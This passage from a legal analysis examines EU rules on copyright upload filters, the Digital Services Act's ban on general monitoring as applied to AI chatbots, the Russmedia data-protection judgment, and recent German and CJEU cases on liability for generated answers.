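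Her general point is sound, since Article 17(9) would have no purpose if filters never made mistakes. The Pirate Bay is a weaker comparison because that case concerned access to a site devoted largely to infringement, whereas people use a video platform mostly for other things. Saugmandsgaard Øe also tolerated errors, but only a negligible number. He concluded that Article 17(7) rules out filtering a certain type of work if no tool can do so without a significant rate of wrongful blocks. Neither he nor the Court gave a figure.

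The second limit concerns who decides that an upload is unlawful. Under paragraph 90, a platform cannot be required to block content if it would first have to assess the content independently, taking into account the rightholder's information and any copyright exceptions. The Court took this condition from its Facebook judgment, but in that case a judge had already examined the post and found it unlawful, whereas under Article 17 the platform acts on a rightholder's information without a judge having examined the upload.

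The Court did not accept the view of Reda and colleagues that a filtering duty must start from a court's finding of infringement. Its judgment also made it harder to defend defining general monitoring as the scanning of all users' content. To find one song, a platform has to compare it with all uploads, as the Advocate General acknowledged, yet the Court upheld the duty under an article that forbids general monitoring. It did not explain how this fits with its refusal to allow a search of Mc Fadden's network for one recording. The safest reading is that the judgment settles the question for content-sharing providers and weakens the scanning definition elsewhere.

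Paragraph 91 covers cases that a filter cannot resolve, where a platform can deal with an infringement only after a rightholder has reported it. The notice must contain enough information for the platform to see that the upload is unlawful "without a detailed legal examination". If the critic's review turned out to infringe copyright, the record company could still have it removed this way.

### Block first, or publish first?

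The governments that defended Article 17 disagreed with the EU institutions about how it worked. Spain and France argued that platforms could block every upload containing a listed work and restore the lawful ones after a complaint. The critic's review would then stay offline until the critic won a dispute. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission argued that the filter itself had to let lawful uses through, and that complaints were only for cases where it failed.

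Saugmandsgaard Øe supported the institutions because the text forbids preventing lawful uploads from being available, and a lawful upload that stays blocked until its user complains is not available. He also relied on the drafting history, in which lawmakers first treated the complaints procedure as the means of protecting lawful uses and later put the two in separate provisions. He added that many users would not complain because they were unsure of their rights, that some would stop posting, and that commentary on current events could lose its audience within days.

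The Court reached the same result more briefly. It described the complaints procedure as "additional" to the protections in Article 17(7) and (8), and as a remedy when platforms block lawful content despite them. In *The Meaning of “Additional” in the Poland ruling of the Court of Justice*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post, Martin Senftleben concludes that every system needs both protection before blocking and a remedy afterwards. This is a fair reading of paragraph 93. He also argues that the protection before blocking must include a button for marking an upload as a quotation or parody. The Court did not mention such a button, and a platform might protect these uses in another way.

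### The Advocate General's narrower proposal

The terms "adequately" and "independent assessment" do not specify exactly which uploads a platform should block. Saugmandsgaard Øe had proposed a more definite rule, under which Article 17 would require platforms to block in advance only manifest infringements, meaning content identical or equivalent to a work that a rightholder has identified. As in his 2020 opinion, this includes plain copies and copies mirrored or played at a different speed to evade the filter.

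Under the Advocate General's approach, an upload would count as lawful and have to go online whenever a copyright exception was reasonably conceivable. This would include short extracts in longer videos and works that transform the original. Rightholders could still report such uploads, and a court would decide the difficult cases. The Advocate General accepted that some infringing uploads would get through, because he read Article 17 as treating the blocking of lawful content as the more serious error.

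Under the rule, the filter may also block a complete copy of the song uploaded by a user who has a licence, because an infringement is highly probable. The user then has to prove the licence in the complaints procedure. The proposal therefore protects lawful users in advance only if their uploads look different from a plain copy.

He suggested applying the rule through thresholds for automatic blocking. A platform might block a video if a large enough part of it matched the reference file, and let it through if the match was short enough to be a quotation. Users could also flag an upload as lawful, which would lead to a manual check. He wanted the thresholds to be set through a transparent process supervised by public authorities, not by platforms or rightholders alone.

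Scholars disagree about how much of the Advocate General's opinion the Court adopted. In paragraph 85, the Court endorsed the passages that require filters to respect lawful uses from the start. It did not cite the passages on manifest infringements, and it never used the word "manifest".

Quintais (2022) argues in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* that filters can meet the Court's conditions only if they are confined to obvious infringements and equivalent content. His reasons are that the duty to protect lawful uploads ranks above the duty to prevent infringements, and that platforms have admitted their tools cannot recognise a quotation or parody. COMMUNIA (2022), a civil-society organisation that campaigns for users' rights in copyright, said on the day of the judgment that the Court had confirmed the organisation's position that filters may block only manifestly infringing uploads.

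Quintais's version is more accurate because he presents the rule as following from both the judgment and the state of the technology, so it may change if the technology improves. A filter that could recognise parody as reliably as a copyright lawyer might distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, as paragraph 86 requires. The Advocate General's rule would still prevent it from blocking a doubtful parody in advance, because he objected to private companies deciding such questions at all, especially under threat of liability. Paragraph 90 can support either outcome, depending on whether a machine's judgment about parody counts as an independent assessment by the platform, which the Court has not decided.

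The two approaches also affect what the Commission calls "earmarking". Its June 2021 guidance lets rightholders mark content whose unauthorised upload could cause them significant economic harm, such as an unreleased film or highlights of a recent football match. Platforms must take particular care with marked content, which could mean blocking uploads that are not manifestly infringing. In a postscript, Saugmandsgaard Øe rejected earmarking if it meant blocking uploads because a rightholder claimed a risk of economic harm. Quintais finds it hard to reconcile with the judgment. The Court did not mention earmarking, but paragraph 86 is a strong argument against it, because a rightholder's potential loss has no bearing on whether a fan's clip is a lawful quotation.

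### Did the Court assume filters that do not exist?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, welcomed the protection for users but criticised the Court for avoiding the central issue of whether anyone could ever reasonably use automated tools for filtering. The Court did not explain when platforms should block and when they should not. EFF also criticised the Court for relying on the Facebook judgment, which it said ignored how automated search tools work in practice.

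The criticism has a strong technical basis. The opinion describes the main tools. Hashing gives each file a unique code and finds only exact copies. Watermarking places a marker in the original and finds only copies of the marked file. Fingerprinting is more robust and can match a few seconds of music or a reversed film image, but it cannot tell whether the use of that content infringes copyright. Better matching can make this problem worse, because a tool that recognises shorter extracts will catch more quotations.

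The Court upheld Article 17 without claiming that filters could judge context. It assessed whether the legislation was valid, and paragraph 71 leaves national laws and platforms' actual measures open to later challenge. The Court also did not require platforms to filter everything. If no tool can adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads of a certain kind, the consistent reading is that Article 17 does not require platforms to block them automatically and leaves rightholders to send notices. The Advocate General said this explicitly, and paragraph 91 of the judgment supports it. A platform can meet this standard with existing tools by blocking only complete or nearly complete copies.

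The criticism is more persuasive about the reasoning than about the result. The judgment gives no error rates for any tool, so it doesn't show whether a particular filter meets the Court's standard. Commentators also interpret the available figures differently. Rosati treats the small share of disputed blocking claims on YouTube as a sign that its filter works, while Quintais treats it as evidence that users seldom complain. The Court also expected filters to protect copyright better than notices would. If platforms may filter only plain copies, that advantage is smaller than the judgment implies, although plain copies probably harm rightholders most because they compete directly with the original.

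### Who has to provide the safeguards?

Before the judgment, Geiger and Jütte (2021) called Article 17's compatibility with freedom of expression "extremely fragile". Afterwards, they argued in *Constitutional Safeguards in the “Freedom of Expression Triangle”*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer blog, that the Court had shifted the protection of fundamental rights to the member states, and indirectly to platforms and rightholders. They expected a patchwork of national rules because Article 17 is vague about the mechanisms that protect users' rights. They also suggested that the Court could have annulled the article on the ground that a directive meant to harmonise national laws was failing to do so. Poland had not made that argument, as its only plea concerned freedom of expression.

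The judgment assigns tasks to the EU legislature, member states and platforms. The Court held that legislation restricting a right must contain minimum safeguards (paragraph 67) and that the EU legislature had provided them (paragraph 98). Member states must choose an interpretation of Article 17 that strikes a fair balance between the rights involved, and their courts must do the same when they apply national law (paragraph 99). The Court also accepted that platforms may need to choose the specific measures themselves (paragraph 75). These paragraphs do not settle who decides details such as how many seconds of a song a filter may treat as infringing.

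Felix Reda and Paul Keller try to fill the gap in *CJEU upholds Article 17, but not in the form (most) Member States imagined* (2022), also on a Wolters Kluwer blog. They argue that if a platform must not judge the legality of uploads independently, it cannot be expected to decide what counts as an obvious infringement for its filter either. The legislature has to define that, so a member state that merely copies Article 17 into national law has probably not done enough.

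Rosati, by contrast, argues that copying Article 17 is the safest choice for member states. The Court found that the article contains appropriate safeguards, so national law that copies it faithfully contains them too. In her view, member states that add their own rules on presumed lawful uses breach EU law.

The judgment partly supports each side. Rosati is right that a national law can hardly be invalid merely for repeating a text that the Court has upheld. But a law that copies the text leaves the hardest decision to the platform, which is liable to rightholders if it blocks too little. Reda and Keller are right about that problem, but their solution does not follow from paragraph 90. The rule against judging individual uploads does not forbid setting a technical threshold, and paragraph 75 gives platforms some freedom over their measures. The Advocate General takes the more workable position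 that the EU legislature must define the substance of the safeguards, while the member states and the Commission may work out the technical details.

In *Mandatory filtering does not always violate freedom of expression* (2023), Husovec also counts EU lawmakers' central responsibility for the quality of their legislation among the main lessons of the case. This responsibility matters because, as Geiger and Jütte point out, platforms cannot be directly reviewed under the Charter, whereas users can enforce rights that lawmakers write into copyright law. Geiger and Jütte also want an EU body to develop standards for targeted filtering, since national regulators might reach different answers.

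### The judgment as a checklist

The Court ruled on copyright and on one type of platform. Restated as conditions for a law that requires a prevention filter, its judgment contains these points:

1. **Responsibility.** If companies can avoid liability only by filtering, the lawmaker is responsible for the restriction on users' rights, even if the law never mentions filters (paragraphs 53 to 58).
2. **Legal basis.** The law itself must define the scope of the restriction. It may use open terms and leave companies a choice of measures (paragraphs 64 and 72 to 75).
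3. **Essence.** The law must protect lawful content as a result to be achieved, and not merely ask companies to try (paragraphs 76 to 81).
4. **Aim and necessity.** The filter must serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights, and no milder measure may be equally effective (paragraphs 65, 82 and 83).
5. **Adequate distinction.** The filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. One that cannot do so is incompatible with freedom of expression (paragraphs 85 and 86).
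6. **No independent assessment.** The law must not impose general monitoring or require companies to block content whose illegality they would have to assess independently (paragraphs 90 and 91).
7. **Specific information.** A company's liability for failing to block must depend on its having received relevant and necessary information about the content (paragraph 89).
8. **Users' rights.** Users must be able to rely on the exceptions that protect expression, and companies must tell them so (paragraphs 87 and 88).
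9. **Remedies.** Users need a prompt complaints procedure with human review, an impartial out-of-court body and access to a court. These remedies add to the protection before blocking and cannot replace it (paragraphs 93 to 95).
10. **Guidance.** Public authorities should develop guidance with companies, rightholders and users (paragraphs 96 and 97).
11. **Application.** National lawmakers, authorities and courts must interpret the rules in a way that keeps a fair balance between the rights involved (paragraph 99).

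## Does the ban on general monitoring protect AI providers?

The ban on general monitoring, now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, protects only providers of intermediary services. A company that has to filter its AI system's answers can rely on the ban only if producing those answers is part of such a service. The Court has not ruled on whether it is. German courts have begun to decide who is responsible for AI-generated statements, and the European Commission has classified one chatbot as a search engine. However, a 2025 judgment on an advertising site shows that data protection law can require checks before publication even from a service that stores other people's content.

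### What the definition covers

Two of the Act's categories besides ordinary hosting matter for AI. An online platform is a host that also makes the information it stores available to the public. An online search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format".

A generated picture meets only half of the definition of hosting. The service stores it at the user's request, but the user provided only the prompt. A prompt that the service keeps in the user's history meets the whole definition.

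The wording of Article 8 is broader. It refers to information that intermediaries "transmit or store", without specifying who must have provided it. A company could argue that it is a host because it stores its users' chats, and that the ban therefore covers everything in them, including the answers. But EU law classifies activities rather than companies, as Michael FitzGerald points out in *Judicial De-Simplification* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), citing the Commission's 1998 proposal for the E-Commerce Directive. Composing an answer is a different activity from storing it, and an output filter usually checks the answer before there is anything to store for the user.

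### Whose content is an answer?

The main reason to treat an answer as the company's own content is that the company selects the training data, trains the model and can change how it responds. Under Recital 18 of the Digital Services Act, the liability exemptions do not apply to a provider that plays an active role giving it knowledge of, or control over, users' information. An AI company does not know each answer in advance, but it has far more influence over the content than a host does. Another reason is that if a chatbot invents an accusation, no third party wrote it and the user only asked a question, so exempting the company could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

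The argument for treating the answer as user content is that nothing appears until a user asks for it, the user chooses the subject, and the software processes the request without any employee seeing it. This describes some uses fairly. If a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation, nearly all the substance of the result comes from the user, and a company that had to check it for defamation would be in much the same position as a host. The argument fits poorly when a user asks what a politician has done wrong, because the user supplies no accusation. A court could classify answers by how much of their substance the user supplied, but that test would be hard to apply to millions of chats.

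The AI Act gives providers limited support. Recital 118 covers AI systems built into intermediary services, and places those in the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act's rules on managing risk. Recital 120 links the duty to mark AI-generated content to the efforts of those platforms and search engines against harmful content such as disinformation. Recital 119 goes further by accepting that companies may offer AI systems as intermediary services, or as parts of them, and calls for a technology-neutral reading of the Digital Services Act.

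Recital 119 gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single output. This supports treating such a chatbot as a search engine. It does not make every answer user content, and a recital in one law cannot change the definition of hosting in another.

### German rulings on AI statements

German courts have approached the question mainly through the law on reputation, which distinguishes those who make a statement from those who help others find it. A search engine normally belongs to the second group and has to act only once it learns of an obvious infringement. But it is as responsible as an author if a reasonable user would think it had adopted the statement as its own.

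In August 2025, the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any public money. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact then obtained an injunction against xAI. (LG stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court.)

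On 23 September 2025, the court in LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court held that xAI had adopted the statements by presenting them on Grok's account, even though an AI system had written the post. Grok's output described its statements as fact-based, so users would give them particular weight. The three-page order is an interim measure and does not discuss the Digital Services Act. The published version lists its finality as "unknown".

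A Munich court directly examined the hosting exemption in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026. A publishing house and its subsidiary sued over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. When a user typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "yes", associated the publisher with subscription traps and unrelated companies, and advised readers on what to do. None of the linked pages made that association.

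The court held that the overview was Google's own content, because the AI had evaluated the search results in its own words and structure and had added claims that the sources did not contain. Only Google could influence the algorithms. The court rejected the defence that users could check the links, since the chance to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who makes it. Google therefore could not rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act.

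The judgment does not require Google to check every overview in advance. The court left open whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. It would limit the duty to obvious infringements for ordinary search results, but refused to do so for overviews because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court also held that switching off one answer was not enough, since the system could generate similar content again. Google would probably need an output filter for the prohibited statements. A host could face a similar order under the Court's Facebook judgment, because a judge has already examined the statements.

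Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected to AI-generated answers that named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. The court rejected its trade mark claim, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognises the answers as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on what the answers contained.

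SKW Schwarz reconciles the two decisions by comparing how far each text departed from its sources. The answers in the Berlin case stayed close to the search results, while the overview in the Munich case drew conclusions that no source supported. The legal questions also differed, since a trade mark claim requires Google to have used the mark in its own commercial communication. But the courts still disagree about whether designing the algorithms counts as influence over the content, which the Munich court accepted and the Berlin court did not. On the Munich court's reasoning, the provider of a chatbot that answers from its training alone is in a weaker position than Google, because it has no search results to point to.

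All three decisions come from first-instance courts in interim proceedings, so they do not bind other courts. None of them concerned a statute that requires filtering. But they suggest that an AI company will struggle to argue that an accusation generated by its system is someone else's content.

### Four kinds of service

A stand-alone chatbot or image generator without web search has the weakest claim to protection under the ban. It is probably a host for saved chats and uploaded files, but not for the answers it generates. Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe similarly explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026) that the Act can apply to AI tools inside the services it covers, but not to separate apps that turn photographs of people into nude images. A company outside the Act is free of its duties but also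 lacks the protection of Article 8.

A social network with a built-in chatbot is clearly an intermediary. The largest networks must assess the risks of new features, which allowed the Commission to open an investigation into X under the Act over Grok's images. But a network's protection for a particular post depends on whose content the post is. If a user generates a picture with Grok and posts it, the user has provided that information, so X should be able to rely on the hosting exemption and the monitoring ban for it. A reply from Grok's own account is different because the Hamburg court attributed such replies to xAI.

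A chatbot with web search has the strongest claim to protection under the ban. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and PPC Land (2026) reports that ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million. Designation brings the Act's strictest duties, including regular assessments of systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. PPC Land gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, while the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) puts it in January 2027.

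Scholars had called for this designation. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (February 2026) argued that the Act must be interpreted functionally, so a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The designation also helps OpenAI. Since the Act defines a search engine as a type of intermediary service, the Commission can hardly treat ChatGPT as a search engine and deny that Article 8 applies to it at all.

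How much protection the Commission's classification gives is uncertain. It does not bind the Court, and it fits web searches better than answers that ChatGPT produces without searching. Article 8 covers only information that the provider transmits or stores, which may include the web pages the chatbot retrieves but not the text it writes about them. In the Munich case, the court treated the overview as Google's own content even though Google Search is also a designated search engine.

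The fourth kind of service is a site where people publish models or generated images. If users upload the files, the site stores information that they provided, and the definition doesn't depend on whether software produced an image. Model weights are also information, so a site that lets developers publish them for download should count as a host. This follows from the wording of the Act, not from a ruling. A site that also runs the models and generates images for visitors would be a host for the uploads but perhaps not for the images it generates.

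### The Russmedia judgment

The hosting exemption and the monitoring ban may not protect a company, even one that qualifies for them, if the claim concerns personal data. Russmedia Digital owns publi24.ro, a Romanian site for classified advertisements. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

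According to the Court's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman €7,000 in damages. On appeal, another court ruled that Russmedia was merely a host and not liable for users' content. The Court of Appeal of Cluj then asked the Court of Justice whether the hosting exemption applied to claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

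The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Processors, which only handle data on a controller's behalf, have fewer duties. According to FitzGerald, Advocate General Szpunar proposed treating Russmedia as a controller for some of its activities and a processor for others. On 2 December 2025, the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears important cases, rejected that proposal.

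The Court first found that the advertisement contained sensitive data, a category that includes information about a person's sex life, health, religion and political opinions. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that the data counted as sensitive even though the claim was false. The Court then held that Russmedia was a controller. The site's terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on users' content, and it published the data for its own commercial purposes. It also allowed anonymous advertisements and set the parameters for their distribution. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) describes Russmedia and the user who posted the advertisement as joint controllers.

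As a controller, the operator of such a marketplace must take appropriate measures before publication. It has to:

- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- check whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear;
- refuse publication if not, unless that person has given explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies.

After publication, the operator must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements, but this duty does not make it liable for every copy.

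The Court held that the E-Commerce Directive's liability rules and its ban on general monitoring "cannot interfere" with the GDPR (paragraph 135). It added that the new duties were not general monitoring in any event (paragraph 132), but Woods notes that it did not explain why.

### Can Russmedia be reconciled with the monitoring ban?

Neither definition that scholars drew from the earlier cases easily supports this result. Under one, a duty is general if it requires scanning everything, and a site has to examine every advertisement to find those with sensitive data. The other allows a search of everything for a defined item, but sensitive data is a broad category. Woods contrasts the duty with checking uploads against a database of known child abuse images. The operator also has to decide whether consent or an exception covers the advertisement, which looks much like the independent assessment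 that the Court refused to require of Facebook.

The simplest explanation is that the ban did not apply. The E-Commerce Directive excluded questions covered by data protection law from its scope, so it could not limit what the GDPR requires. On that explanation, paragraph 132 was unnecessary. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) assumes that the GDPR now takes the same priority over the Digital Services Act, including Article 8.

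That assumption can be challenged, because the Digital Services Act applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, wording that is less deferential than the old exclusion. Daphne Keller, director of platform regulation at Stanford's law and technology programme, considers in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts* (2026) whether this puts the two laws on an equal footing. She reports scepticism among European specialists, but points to a more detailed defence of the idea in Tobias Mast's *Responsibility in the Platform Quadrangle* (2026), which seeks a relationship between the laws that respects fundamental rights. She also notes that the old ban restricted only member states, so a monitoring duty under an EU regulation may have fallen outside it, whereas Article 8 of the Digital Services Act has no such limit.

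Other commentators reconcile the judgment with the ban by limiting the judgment to its facts. FitzGerald reports that lawyers at Bird & Bird think it could be confined to sensitive data in intentionally harmful sexual content. A middle position would apply it only to online marketplaces. He finds little in the reasoning to support either limit, and notes that a platform would still have to check all posts to find the few that the judgment covers. At the other extreme is Daphne Keller's early reaction, which he quotes, that the Court might have "casually dismantled 80% of the DSA".

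Courts may adopt the narrow readings in later cases, because they have good reasons to want them. But even on those readings, it is unclear how searching all advertisements counts as specific monitoring. Until the Court rules on Article 8, it is safest to assume that data protection law overrode the ban in Russmedia, and to treat paragraph 132 as an assertion the Court has yet to justify.

### Outputs about real people

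An AI company fits the GDPR's definition of a controller more easily than Russmedia did. It decides why and how its model produces a statement or picture, including one about a named person, so there is no need to examine its terms of use. If it is a controller, the GDPR's rules on accuracy and sensitive data apply to the output, and after Russmedia the company could not avoid them by claiming to be a host. Whether an answer is user content would then matter much less. Only individuals can use this route. The Munich court did not apply the GDPR because the claimants were companies.

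Applied literally, the duties in Russmedia would be very demanding for an image generator. If a user asked for a picture of a singer in a hospital bed, the generator would have to recognise that the picture concerned health, check whether the user was the singer and, if not, refuse unless the singer had explicitly consented or another exception applied. Daphne Keller lists harmless social media posts that raise the same problem, such as a Diwali greeting, which suggests the recipient's religion, or a photograph of someone in a wheelchair. A chatbot would face the same problem if a user asked for help with a get-well card for a named colleague.

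The law may require less of AI providers. The Court said that the measures must suit the context and the likelihood and severity of the risks. It relied on the danger that others would copy a public advertisement until the woman could no longer have it deleted. A chatbot's answer to one user does not create that danger unless the user shares it. The GDPR also permits the processing of sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves. This exception covers much of what chatbots report about politicians and celebrities, but not invented claims.

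Public output is closer to the facts of Russmedia than private chats are. Grok's replies on X are visible to everyone, and a site where users publish generated sexual images of real people resembles publi24.ro in almost every relevant respect. Woods thinks the judgment could in principle extend to intimate images shared without consent. A duty to check before publication is a realistic prospect for such sites but much more speculative for private chats. The Court has not yet applied Russmedia to either kind of AI output.

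### Statutory protection and Charter protection

Article 8 probably leaves much of generative AI unprotected. It should protect sites that host models or images, and it may protect a chatbot's web search, but a provider is probably not transmitting or storing a user's information when its model generates an answer. This is an inference from the statute's definitions and the German rulings on liability. No court has decided whether Article 8 prevents a duty to filter generated answers.

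The Charter applies whether or not a provider counts as a host. In the Polish case, the Court tested the filtering duty against users' freedom of expression even though Article 17 had taken content-sharing providers out of the hosting exemption. The same test should apply to a law that forced an AI company to block answers, even if every answer counted as the company's own content. This is also an inference, because no court has reviewed a filtering mandate for generative AI under the Charter.

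The Charter protects providers less reliably than the ban does, because lawmakers can justify restricting Charter rights and because litigants have to argue for the limits it sets. In Russmedia, the Court required checks before publication without weighing freedom of expression or the freedom to conduct a business, although Daphne Keller thinks this leaves room for litigants to raise those freedoms. Courts may also give AI output little weight as speech. The Munich court, applying the German constitution, saw a generated opinion mainly as part of Google's business and only secondarily as an expression of Google's views. That reasoning concerns Google's own speech, but a user who asks a lawful question has a separate interest in the answer.

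## Does copyright law already require chatbots to filter outputs?

No EU statute requires chatbot providers to filter their answers for copyright, but the risk of liability can push them to do so, as it does with platforms under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. A year before it upheld that article, the Court of Justice had interpreted older copyright rules in a way that also pushed platforms to filter, although those rules contain no filtering provision.

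The main authorities on chatbots so far are an Advocate General's opinion and a German regional court's judgment. They differ on whether a provider can avoid liability by taking good precautions.

### YouTube and Cyando

The Court decided *YouTube and Cyando* (C-682/18 and C-683/18) on 22 June 2021. Both cases concerned files that users posted. The music producer Frank Peterson objected to recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman that appeared on YouTube in 2008 and reappeared after YouTube blocked them. The publisher Elsevier objected to medical textbooks on Uploaded, Cyando's service for storing files and sharing download links. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the platforms had themselves communicated the works to the public, an act that the 2001 copyright directive reserves for rightholders. Article 17 did not yet apply.

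The Court held that a platform does not communicate its users' illegal uploads merely by existing. It has to contribute more than that to the public's access. The Court gave examples of platforms that do:

- a platform that knows a specific item is illegal and does not quickly remove or block it;
- a platform that knows, or ought to know, that its users generally infringe copyright, and does not take the appropriate technological measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take to counter infringements credibly and effectively;
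- a platform that helps select illegal content, offers tools meant for sharing it or knowingly promotes such sharing, which its financial model may show.

Every large platform knows in a general sense that some of its users infringe copyright. It must therefore take effective measures to prevent this, or it is liable for its users' infringements as if they were its own and loses the hosting exemption for that content.

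The Court left the German court to assess which measures are appropriate, but mentioned those that YouTube already had, including a notification button and content recognition software. It added that a platform does not lose the hosting exemption just because it uses software to detect infringements. When the Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in 2022, it considered Cyando's measures insufficient because they only reacted to infringements. If that is right, a diligent platform has to act in advance, which in practice usually means a prevention filter.

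A chatbot's user uploads no infringing text, so a court first has to decide whose act the answer is.

### The dolphin article

Like Company's case against Google raises this question. One of the company's portals, balatonkornyeke.hu, is a free site with articles about Lake Balaton that earns money from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The company says that Google infringed its rights continuously from June 2023 to the end of May 2024. It relies on Article 15(1) of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which gives press publishers rights over online services copying their publications or making them available. At the hearing, the company confirmed that it was not claiming copyright in the articles themselves.

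On 21 July 2023, the site reported that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, something he said he had dreamed of for more than 20 years. A user later asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the article. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (The figures do not even fit together, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

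The invented pool is an odd example for a case about copying. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes a dispute over a chatbot displaying text "partially identical" to a publisher's website. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious. An output filter that looked for copied wording would probably have let the invented pool through, and the invention would not have infringed copyright. The error might matter in a defamation or data protection case if it harmed someone, but a publisher's right over its text does not require a chatbot to be accurate.

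### Which answers infringe

Gemini answers questions about current events using web pages it fetches at that moment, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar regards this as an online use of the articles, so the publisher's right can apply. He would find an infringement of the right of reproduction in two situations.

If a chatbot gets around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall or a block on automated copying, the use can infringe even if the answer contains only facts. An output filter cannot prevent this because the infringement happens before there is an answer to check, so the provider has to control what its system retrieves.

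According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the press publishers' right protects an article's particular form of expression but not the facts it reports, because the aim is to protect the publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news. A chatbot's answer infringes the right if it reuses that form recognisably, to the point that a reader no longer needs the original.

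If a chatbot answers that Kozsó has wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to the lake for more than 20 years and still hopes to, the answer should be lawful because it repeats only facts, even if the reader is satisfied and never visits the publisher's site. But if the chatbot retells the article sentence by sentence and swaps in a few synonyms, it may infringe. Rijo reports that Szpunar does not accept that paraphrasing alone takes an answer outside the publisher's rights.

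Szpunar adds a requirement for the right to make an article available to the public. As a rule, a chatbot infringes this right only if the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to users' queries about the article. On this approach, a single answer that follows an article too closely may reproduce it without making it available to the public.

A filter for this test would be easier to build than an upload filter in one respect, because a chatbot that has just fetched an article already has the text to compare with its answer, whereas a platform needs reference files from rightholders. The provider can measure how many words the two share and have the model rewrite an answer that is too close. But the amount of shared wording does not show whether a reader still needs the original. A close paraphrase may replace its source while sharing few exact phrases with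 it, and a fair summary of a short news item may share many because there are few ways to state the facts.

### When the provider is responsible

Szpunar then considers whether the provider carries out these acts. He proposes that the provider is responsible if the acts are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition closely follows *YouTube and Cyando*, although the infringing acts in that case were users' uploads rather than a chatbot's own answers.

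The two conditions are alternatives, so a provider whose business model inherently involves the infringing acts cannot rely on its precautions. Retrieving press articles is part of any chatbot that answers questions about the news. If retrieval alone met this condition, every such provider would be responsible, whatever precautions it took. It makes more sense to apply the condition to infringing uses, such as a service that promises readers the full content of paid articles. A provider that merely retrieves articles to answer questions would then have to show credible and effective measures.

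Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the opinion does not specify those measures and suggests three obvious candidates: instructions to the model not to quote, limits on the length of passages it reproduces, and a comparison of the answer with the original. Only the comparison is clearly an output filter. The instructions shape how the model writes, and a length limit could work as either an instruction or a filter. A provider whose instructions worked well enough might therefore meet the standard without blocking any answers.

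Google apparently already meets Szpunar's standard. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar writes at point 238 that Google seems to have appropriate measures in place. He also doubts that the dolphin answer infringes at all. His standard therefore looks less demanding than Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* suggests, although the Hungarian court would still have to examine the facts.

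### The balance between publishers and chatbots

Szpunar argues that his interpretation strikes a fair balance between the rights and interests involved. Chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it (point 233), but chatbots that evade access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value (point 234). He believes publishers would have a strong bargaining position because they could block automated copying and sue over recognisable answers, and because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news (point 235).

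Schrepel, who writes on competition law, counted 34 points in the opinion that make a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. His main criticism concerns publishers' bargaining position. At point 227, Szpunar says that Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results. Szpunar gives this as a reason not to treat an open website as consent to reuse. Schrepel sees it as evidence that publishers cannot realistically refuse, since a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another.

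The criticism also matters for filtering. A filter on a chatbot's answers is an additional safeguard if publishers can safely block the chatbot's access. If they cannot, they depend mainly on the rule against recognisable answers, and "appropriate measures" becomes the most important term in the proposal. A court that accepted Schrepel's account of the market would have a reason to interpret that term strictly. That would not justify blocking answers that contain only facts, because publishers have no right over facts, however weak their position.

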